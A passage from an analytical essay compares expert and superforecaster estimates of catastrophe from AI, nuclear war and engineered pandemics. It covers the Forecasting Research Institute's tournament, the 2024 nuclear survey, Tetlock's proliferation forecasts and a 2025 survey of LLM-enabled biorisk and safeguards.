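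Because of this precaution, the surveys left no written record of why the biorisk experts and superforecasters disagreed. The biorisk experts' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen was 100 times the superforecasters', a wider gap than for any other risk by 2100. The separation was also incomplete, because the main contest asked about a pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity and about biological attacks killing more than 1,000 or 100,000 people. Teams also debated in general terms how hard it would be to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus. Organisers who want the reasons without the hazard could question a few specialists in private, as the reactor studies did, and publish only the numbers.

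### The estimates for 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million of the eight billion people alive, so the destruction of a large city by a nuclear bomb would not count. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Both events are far larger than the attacks in the Lugar Survey.

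The overall medians in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the medians for nuclear weapons from a later post by the institute, and the others from Hadshar and Williams. The superforecasters' figures are based on forecasts from 88 people for AI and nuclear weapons and 73 for pathogens.

| Cause, by 2100 | Experts who answered | Experts: catastrophe / extinction | Superforecasters: catastrophe / extinction |
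|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | All fields | 20% / 6% | 9% / 1% |
| AI | 30 AI experts (29 on extinction) | 12% / 3% | 2.13% / 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 nuclear experts | 8% / 0.55% | 4% / 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 7 biorisk experts | 3% / 1% | 0.8% / 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 7 biorisk experts | 0.85% / 0.01% | 1% / 0.0018% |

The figures for pathogens are the least reliable. These medians come from the second survey, which only seven biorisk experts completed, down from fourteen in the first. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so one more or one fewer participant could have changed it noticeably.

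Experts and superforecasters came closest on risks for which history offers some guidance. They nearly agreed on the risk of catastrophe from natural pathogens, and both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts at about 0.004 percent, so the experts did not give high estimates for every risk. History offers much less guidance on nuclear war. Some forecasters counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as two attacks, some as one, and some as none because neither met the definition of a catastrophe. One team noted that this choice could change an estimate tenfold or more. Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. That dispute matters more for extinction than for catastrophe, which may explain why the experts' median estimate was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but seven times theirs for extinction.

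Very small probability estimates call for particular caution. The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47 percent, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1 percent. Other causes, or the fact that medians need not add up, could explain the difference, but people also write "1 percent" when they mean "very unlikely".

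A parallel survey of the public shows how much such answers can change. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The organisers then showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. When the organisers later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list, so the second answer is not obviously better than the first. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters took this test. They are more used to thinking about such risks or about probabilities, so their answers would probably have changed less, but how much less is unknown.

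### Specialists on their own field and on others

Nuclear risk allows the best comparison between specialists and other experts. The median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8 percent among both the 13 nuclear experts and the 45 experts from other fields. It was 7.24 percent among the 15 generalists, who studied long-run threats in general. For extinction, the nuclear experts gave 0.55 percent, the experts from other fields 0.19 percent and the generalists 0.7 percent.

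Richard Betts suggested that worriers are drawn to the study of proliferation. On that basis alone, nuclear specialists should have rated the risk of nuclear catastrophe higher than specialists in AI or climate did, but they did not. Betts may still be right about experts as a class, because everyone in the comparison had chosen to study some possible disaster.

The tournament also asked about a smaller and nearer event, a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030. The median probability was 4 percent among 37 superforecasters, 4.5 percent among four nuclear experts and 6 percent among 12 experts from other fields. Four people are too few to support any conclusion about nuclear experts as a profession, and the institute later surveyed a much larger nuclear panel.

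The biorisk experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity was 10.25 percent, compared with the superforecasters' 4 percent. Yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, for both state and non-state attacks, and the superforecasters' medians were higher. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a catastrophe could happen, or that they had other ways in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The questions' different dates may explain some of the gap, and different people may have answered them, since most of the biorisk questions were optional.

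### Why four months of argument changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts. Forecasts shifted most clearly on extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median fell from 6 percent in their first private forecasts to 3 percent by the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this shift, since news about AI during the tournament could have caused it.

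Between the first survey and the second, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Williams found the same pattern among people who had answered both surveys, so dropouts did not cause it. This was one of the questions that participants could not debate directly.

The format was partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, complained that the tournament spread its efforts at persuasion over too many questions, 59 in all, in an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). The organisers had asked him to concentrate on at least 15 questions, but he would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disputes about AI. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for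 replies from teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. By one reader's count in the same comments, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, described one in which an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. On other questions, he saw people change their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had missed.

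A follow-up study suggests that more time and better conversation would not have closed the gap. The institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The median estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 was about 25 percent in the worried group and about 0.1 percent among the sceptics.

The participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments, but their views hardly converged. The researchers also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The best question they found would, in expectation, narrow the 25-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

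Much of that dispute was about timing. Both groups saw about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a comparable AI disaster over the next 1,000 years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. Ideal reasoners would have adjusted to each other's evidence, but people tend to look for support for what they already think, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. These findings fit the explanation but don't rule out another. The arguments may have been too weak as evidence to change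 even a fair-minded person's view much, which would also fit the 2015 Delphi panel.

Experts and superforecasters agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

### The same pessimists in every field

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. The Lugar data had suggested a similar pattern, but the tournament's organisers could check for it directly because they had each person's answers.

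Karger sees two possible explanations for why people who rate one risk high tend to rate the others high, but no way yet to distinguish between them. Some people may be too pessimistic about everything and others too optimistic. Or the risks may be connected, in which case a reasonable person should rate them high or low together. Someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has grounds to worry about both epidemics and nuclear crises, and someone who expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build should raise their estimates of both AI and biological risks.

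High estimates of AI, nuclear and biological risk are not three separate pieces of evidence that the world is in danger if one general belief about how fragile the world is produced them all. In that case, a reader has learned about the same belief three times. Using a different panel for each field helps only if the panels don't share that belief, and they are more likely to share it if they were recruited through the same organisations. Estimates that depend on knowledge specific to one field, such as how much smoke a burning city would send into the upper atmosphere, are more likely to be separate evidence.

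### The 2025 check on 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarises the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts whose outcomes were known by the middle of 2025. These 38 covered subjects including biological and nuclear weapons, AI and climate technology. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. A comparison group of educated members of the public was far less accurate.

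Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
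| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each result favours the experts' forecast by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent when all four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI. The true ratio is somewhere between that of a single result and 65 to 1. The evidence supports the experts' view of how fast AI advances, but only indirectly supports their view that AI may kill large numbers of people.

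The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. The experts had expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

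Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. A rule that never predicts a biological attack would score well for the same reason, but it would give no warning of one.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend. Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did.

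The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it did not. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had predicted a muddled result the year before, because participants who disagreed strongly about AI risk had made such similar forecasts for the period to 2024 that the outcomes could not show which side was right.

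Participants who did better at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, gave lower estimates of every risk. The best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for the AI experts as a group. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure, but Hadshar points out that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Many of them know one another and have discussed forecasts for years, so their advantage may reflect familiarity more than insight into the future.

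More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9 percent and the superforecasters put it at 1 percent.

### Who counted as an expert

Critics have questioned whether the participants represented their fields. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement regard preventing human extinction as a priority. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students and one was a professor. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he dealt with, but he dealt with only a small fraction of them.

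The organisers largely concede the point. When a reader asked about the biorisk experts, the institute replied that these experts were probably more worried about catastrophe than people at a global health security conference would be, and added a warning to Williams's post. It also said it was unclear what a representative list of biorisk experts would look like. Karger calls the panel a convenience sample. He would have preferred to draw names from a defined population, as Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers did with people who had published computer science papers.

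He argues that the numbers are not necessarily too high. The experts' estimates resemble those from earlier surveys, and the most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him that they declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than the rest. These points are fair, and the choice to take part could have biased either group's estimates up or down. The agreement with earlier surveys is less reassuring, because those surveys may also have drawn on people who had chosen to study catastrophe.

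Karger does not recommend averaging the two groups' forecasts, because the truth could lie outside the range of both. He prefers to check whether a conclusion holds under each set. Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether the benefits of scientific progress outweigh the new dangers it creates. His results differed greatly depending on which group's forecasts he used.

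## The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

Only about a dozen nuclear experts took part in the 2022 tournament. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict, questioned a much larger panel. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

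The researchers began by interviewing 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy, from countries including India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. They were looking for cruxes, which are questions that experts disagree on and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They used the interviews to write two surveys. The first, in spring 2024, covered the overall risk and events that might change it, and the second, that summer, covered policies.

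The team recruited experts by emailing 514 specialists and advertising through professional organisations. It also asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree, which guards against a one-sided panel better than Lugar's personal invitations did. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on the surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

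### The estimates for 2045

The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts, or about a quarter of a percent a year, and 1 percent among the superforecasters. In a comparison group of 401 members of the American public, it was 10 percent. The experts' estimates varied widely, with a quarter of them answering 1 percent or less and another quarter 18.5 percent or more. Those with high estimates pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those with low estimates argued that deterrence has held since 1945, that most leaders are rational, and that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities.

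The superforecasters' 1 percent estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier tournament, in which 88 superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at about 1.8 percent. Any war that deadly would kill far more than 10 million people, so the survey's estimate should have been the higher of the two. Its period was five years shorter, but that is unlikely to explain why it was lower. Evidently a different group of people or different wording can change an estimate this low by a factor of two or more.

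Participants also divided the blame for a hypothetical catastrophe among five pairs of adversaries (Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran) and an "other" category. They gave Russia and NATO the largest share but spread the risk fairly evenly across the five pairs. Experts on three of the four regions offered as specialties tended to give their own region a higher share than other experts did. The difference was statistically significant only for Korea, where the median was 28 percent among specialists and 20 percent among other experts.

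A quarter of the experts were born in the United States and 15 percent in Pakistan, but very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Of the conflicts they judged, only the one between India and Pakistan was in a region well represented on the panel. The survey was available only in English, and most participants worked at universities and think tanks rather than in governments or armed forces. Russian and Chinese specialists might well have disagreed with Americans about what Russian and Chinese leaders would do in a crisis, but nobody knows whether their estimates would have been higher or lower.

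In October 2025 a Harvard seminar discussed an article based on a two-part survey of experts and superforecasters. The seminar announcement, Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), gives the same medians as the 2024 survey, 5 and 1 percent. The article therefore appears to describe the same panel and should not count as independent confirmation.

### How events would change the risk

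For each crux, participants estimated the chance of an event before 2030. They then forecast the chance of catastrophe by 2045 twice, once assuming the event occurs and once assuming it does not. The table shows the median probability of each event and the factor by which the median participant's estimate of catastrophe would rise if the event occurred.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: probability / factor | Superforecasters: probability / factor |
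|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States kills more than 500 people in a year | 5% / 3.1 | 1.8% / 2.8 |
| The same between Russia and another NATO country | 10% / 3 | 5.5% / 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% / 2.3 | 19% / 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% / 1.5 | 30% / 1.2 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills more than 500 people in a year | 20% / 1.4 | 6.5% / 1 |

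These factors are easy to misread. Each compares the risk after an event with the participant's overall estimate, which already allows for the possibility of that event. Take an expert with the median answers on Taiwan. Her overall estimate is 5 percent, and it rises to 11.5 percent if China invades. For the two to be consistent, her estimate without an invasion must be

(5% − 0.25 × 11.5%) / 0.75 ≈ 2.8%.

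She therefore thinks a catastrophe four times as likely in a future with an invasion as in one without.

These forecasts do not show that preventing the invasion would cut the risk to a quarter. If the invasion itself caused the whole difference, it would account for about 43 percent of her total risk, yet the median expert gave China and the United States only 10 to 15 percent of the blame for a catastrophe. Medians from different groups of people do not combine exactly, and only 36 experts gave usable conditional forecasts on Taiwan, but a gap this wide suggests that the experts did not think the invasion would cause the whole increase. An invasion would also be evidence of other changes, for instance that deterrence was weaker than people had thought or that governments had become more willing to take risks. Williams and colleagues warn against reading these answers as causal for the same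 reason.

The median participant's estimate would not change after a summit between adversaries, another North Korean nuclear test, an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or even an accidental nuclear explosion. A deliberate attack would quadruple it. About 15 percent of participants would lower their estimates after an accidental explosion, and some explained that it might frighten governments into taking more care.

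### Six policies, including limits on AI in nuclear command

For the questions on policies, participants had to consider only a policy's causal effects and ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between countries. For example, they could take into account that an arms control treaty would reduce the number of weapons, but not that it showed the two sides were on better terms.

| Policy | Reduction in risk: experts / superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts / superforecasters |
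|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% / 15% | 15% / 10% |
| Failsafe reviews, in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by mistake | 20% / 10% | 15% / 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% / 7% | 20% / 9% |
| Ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% / 5% | 6.5% / 5% |
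| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% / 3% | 10% / 4% |
| Treaty ending production of material for bombs | 9% / 3% | 5% / 5% |
| All six together | 50% / 42% | not asked |

If the six policies worked independently, the experts' median estimates for each would combine to a 65 percent reduction in risk. They gave 50 percent for the package, which makes sense if some policies prevent the same accidents. The superforecasters' medians combine to 36 percent, less than the 42 percent they gave for the package. Combining medians is imprecise, but some superforecasters may also have treated such unlikely cooperation as a sign of a safer world, despite instructions not to.

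Both groups thought the package would remove roughly half the risk, but they disagreed about how large the risk was. The median estimate of the reduction was 2 percentage points among the experts and 0.3 among the superforecasters. A government deciding how much to spend would care more about that difference than about the groups' agreement on the proportion. Williams and colleagues advise against using the results to calculate spending, partly because the survey did not ask about wars that kill far more than 10 million people. They also concede that the list favoured restraint over larger arsenals, which some experts think would make war less likely.

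The policy on AI would bind the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Seventy-eight percent of the experts thought it would reduce the risk, and none thought it would increase it. They considered it the most likely of the six policies to be adopted, and thought that giving a non-profit group $500 million to promote it would raise the chance of adoption from 20 to 30 percent. The experts were not asked how likely AI was to cause a nuclear war, so the 20 percent reduction is weak evidence of how large a danger they thought AI posed.

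### Predicting what colleagues will say

Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 yet, so the researchers again used reciprocal scoring, the tournament's method of judging people by how well they predict others' answers. The rationale is that predicting the median of a well-informed group requires weighing the evidence as that group would, and people who do this well may also be good at forecasting events. Participants predicted the median expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the median expert's answers on five of the cruxes, and the researchers ranked them by how close they came.

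Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting the experts' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe, while experts were better at predicting their colleagues' answers on the cruxes. The third of experts who predicted this median least accurately gave much higher estimates themselves, with a median of 25 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for the middle third and 2 percent for the most accurate third.

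These scores do not show which experts to trust. The pessimists would have made larger errors even if all the experts had assumed that their colleagues thought much as they did. With a median of 5 percent, an expert who believes the risk is 25 percent and guesses that the median is 20 misses by 15 points, while one who believes it is 0.5 percent and guesses 1 misses by only 4. On the cruxes, however, the experts who predicted their colleagues best generally gave higher estimates of catastrophe. Experts also scored well by matching the panel's median, which could itself be far too high or too low.

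### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

The best long-run test of nuclear specialists' forecasts comes from questions that Philip Tetlock asked as a sideline to his study of political experts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last 25-year forecasts fell due in 2022. Four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. The others were highly educated people from other fields.

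Each group considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and estimated how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Three did so: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. In the 25-year forecasts, the specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to the events that happened and 9 percent to those that did not. The non-specialists gave 52 and 13 percent. The specialists' Brier score was 0.05 and the non-specialists' 0.08, while a rule that always predicted no change would have scored 0.12.

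When the specialists gave a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the non-specialists. Their better results therefore did not come from raising more alarms, which counts against the suspicion that people who study proliferation exaggerate it. Most of Lugar's experts overestimated the number of new nuclear states, but they had a harder task than forecasters in 1997, when the likely candidates were unusually clear. Two of those candidates tested weapons the following year.

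Specialists had no such advantage in predicting border changes. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether countries would break up or their borders would move. Specialists in those subjects and non-specialists both scored 0.15 over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has comparable principles for predicting secession.

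The evidence is thin because the successes involve only three countries. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues checked whether luck explained the result by rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, and the specialists kept their lead.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave an average of 5 percent for the next 10 years and 11 percent for the next 25, while non-specialists gave 13 and 18 percent. No such attack occurred, so the specialists' lower forecasts scored better. They would have scored worse if one had occurred before 2007. Over 50 years the two groups almost agreed, at 29 and 30 percent. Williams and colleagues cite the 50-year figures as medians, but they are averages.

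So there is some reason to trust nuclear specialists' forecasts of which countries will build nuclear weapons, such as the 2024 panel's 25 percent estimate for Iran. But the test offers almost no support for their estimates of the risk of nuclear war.

### The dispute over forecasting nuclear war

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against precise forecasts of nuclear war, although the three researchers still want people to make them. The paper describes three workshops on U.S. crises with North Korea, Russia and China, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, held in 2024. The 36 participants included nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters, and nobody on the published list belonged to an institution in Russia or China.

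Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 in which 25 people had already died. The participants then estimated the chance of climbing each of five steps, given that the crisis had reached the one below:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. It detonates a nuclear weapon in the region, possibly only as a demonstration.
4. The United States uses one.
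5. The adversary strikes an American state.

They could also add shortcuts that skipped steps. The overall probability came from multiplying the probabilities along each route and adding the results, much as in the reactor studies.

The experts' estimates varied enormously. For one crisis with China, the highest estimate of the chance of a strike on an American state was about 1 in 11, and the lowest was twenty orders of magnitude smaller. The spread was too wide to tell whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with China. Participants said that escalation was hard to predict, yet their estimates implied that if a crisis escalated fully, it would follow the route they each considered most likely about 70 to 75 percent of the time. They disagreed about which route that was, with five to eight different answers for each crisis.

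Kwong and colleagues attribute the spread to real disagreement about escalation, not to the method. This is only partly convincing, because multiplying the probabilities of five steps magnifies disagreement. An expert who gives each step a 10 percent chance arrives at 1 in 100,000, while one who gives each step 1 percent arrives at 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold difference on each step becomes a 100,000-fold difference in the result. Participants also did not have to estimate the shortcuts, and those who left them blank ruled them out, perhaps without meaning to. Some struggled with conditional probability throughout. Still, experts who give a single step 10 percent and 1 percent disagree substantially about that step, and changing the format would not resolve their disagreement.

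The 2024 survey avoided this multiplication by asking experts for the overall probability directly. Their estimates varied much less, but it is impossible to tell from them at which step of a crisis the experts disagreed. The workshops found no link between expertise and estimates of escalation, whereas the survey's experts gave a probability five times as high as the superforecasters did. The workshops could easily have missed a fivefold difference because they had 36 participants, whose estimates varied so widely.

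Williams and colleagues argue for stating probabilities as numbers mainly because words are vaguer. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30 percent but told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers' interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Another study found that forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad categories. Williams and colleagues accept that numbers can suggest more certainty than anyone has, and that the evidence for skilled forecasting comes mostly from questions resolved within six months.

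Leaders also use such numbers whether or not researchers approve. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward's account that in 2022 American intelligence agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently helped prompt a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Kwong and colleagues want every such estimate to come with a range, and they advise forecasters to round to one significant figure or to the nearest power of ten. By that standard, it is better to report the 2024 result as "between 1 and 20 percent, according to half the experts" than as 5 percent.

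How much the estimates help anyone choose a policy remains in dispute. They helped little at the workshops. When participants were told which step mattered most according to their own estimates, many struggled to suggest a way to make it less likely, and most participants probably recommended what they would have recommended anyway. But the estimates also implied a 40 to 45 percent chance that, if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before another 100 people had died. Preventing such early alerts may therefore deserve more attention than it gets, and that conclusion does not depend on knowing the overall risk of nuclear war.

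Forecasts of smaller events can at least be scored. In *Project Loop*, Open Nuclear Network asks crowds and experts to anticipate nuclear developments before they turn into crises. The 2024 survey also included five questions that resolve in 2026, on topics such as the number of warheads in the world and deaths in the war in Ukraine. Most of the survey's cruxes resolve by 2030.

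## The 2025 survey on language models and epidemics

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would affect the risk of an epidemic started by people. As in the 2024 nuclear survey, participants estimated the risk if certain events occurred. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* that the median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a difficult test. An AI system did so within months of the survey, before the paper was published.

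### The panel

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks in the field. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 27 of the 46 experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, while 11 knew only biosecurity and 8 only laboratory work. Most of the experts had doctorates, and they were a much stronger group of specialists than the seven people whose forecasts produced the 2022 tournament's final medians on pathogens. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical tournaments.

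*We don't know how concerned experts are*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that only 3 percent of the roughly 1,500 experts the institute approached completed the survey, perhaps because the invitation told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. It concludes that the results should not change anyone's views much. People willing to spend that long on a survey about AI and epidemics probably worry about them more than those who decline, so the experts' estimates may well be too high. But the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited for their forecasting records, gave similar answers, which would be surprising if the experts' estimates were high only because worried biologists chose to take part.

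### Why accidents count

The survey's main question was the likelihood in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. "Human-caused" covers an accidental release as well as an attack. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues specify this for a later survey by the same institute. A forecasting question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* also counts both.

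There are good reasons to combine accidents and attacks in one question. Investigators may show that a virus came from a laboratory without learning whether someone released it on purpose, so a question limited to attacks might never resolve. AI could also raise both risks, because a person who gets help with handling a dangerous virus can infect himself by mistake. There is also little historical basis for separating the two, since Williams, Lewis and colleagues note in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* that laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse have both happened, but that few data exist on how often.

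A drawback of the 0.3 percent figure is that readers may take it for an estimate of the risk of bioterrorism, when it also includes accidents and so depends partly on disputed history. Some specialists interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) thought that estimates should reflect how likely it is that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a laboratory leak. One human-caused epidemic of that size since 1945 would be a rate of about 1.2 percent a year, four times the panel's median. An expert who thinks there is a one in four chance that the 1977 pandemic was such a case, and counts no others, would arrive at 0.3 percent without considering terrorism.

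The mix of accidents and attacks also affects how to interpret the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. Suppose that accidents in professional laboratories account for 0.2 percentage points of the original risk, and that AI leaves them unchanged. The remaining risk would then have to grow thirteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, for the total to reach 1.5 percent. An expert who also expects AI to cause more accidents could reach the same forecast with a smaller rise in attacks.

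### The Virology Capabilities Test and the forecasts

Participants first gave a baseline forecast for 2028, with no assumption about AI. They then made the same forecast under thirteen scenarios, each describing something AI could do. For each scenario, they had to imagine that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 had shown this ability. For some scenarios, they forecast the risk again, assuming that governments and AI companies had introduced safeguards.

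One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built with the Center for AI Safety. It measures how well someone can work out why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. A novice would once have needed an experienced colleague's help with this, and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the survey, told TIME that safety experts had long seen such troubleshooting as a significant obstacle for terrorist groups. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience, of which 322 survived review. About two thirds of those include an image. Virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

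The survey's condition was harder to meet than beating that average. AI had to match the best of five teams of virologists.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

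A constant risk of 0.3 percent a year would give about a 3 percent chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade, and 1.5 percent a year would give 14 percent. Some of the other scenarios raised the estimate about as much as the virology test did.

The experts' highest median was for a high score on a troubleshooting test, slightly above their median for half of all non-experts being able to make a live influenza virus with AI's help. This order is odd, because a high test score is only indirect evidence of such an ability. The influenza scenario would largely remove the obstacle whose loss worries biosecurity specialists most. Chance could easily produce a difference of a quarter of a percentage point between medians from 46 people, but the scenarios differ so much in severity that one would expect the influenza scenario to have a clearly higher median. Perhaps many experts settled on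 a figure for "AI is now dangerous" and gave something close to it whenever a scenario sounded alarming. They may also have reasoned that even widespread skill would produce few epidemics, because few people want to cause one.

### How far the experts disagreed

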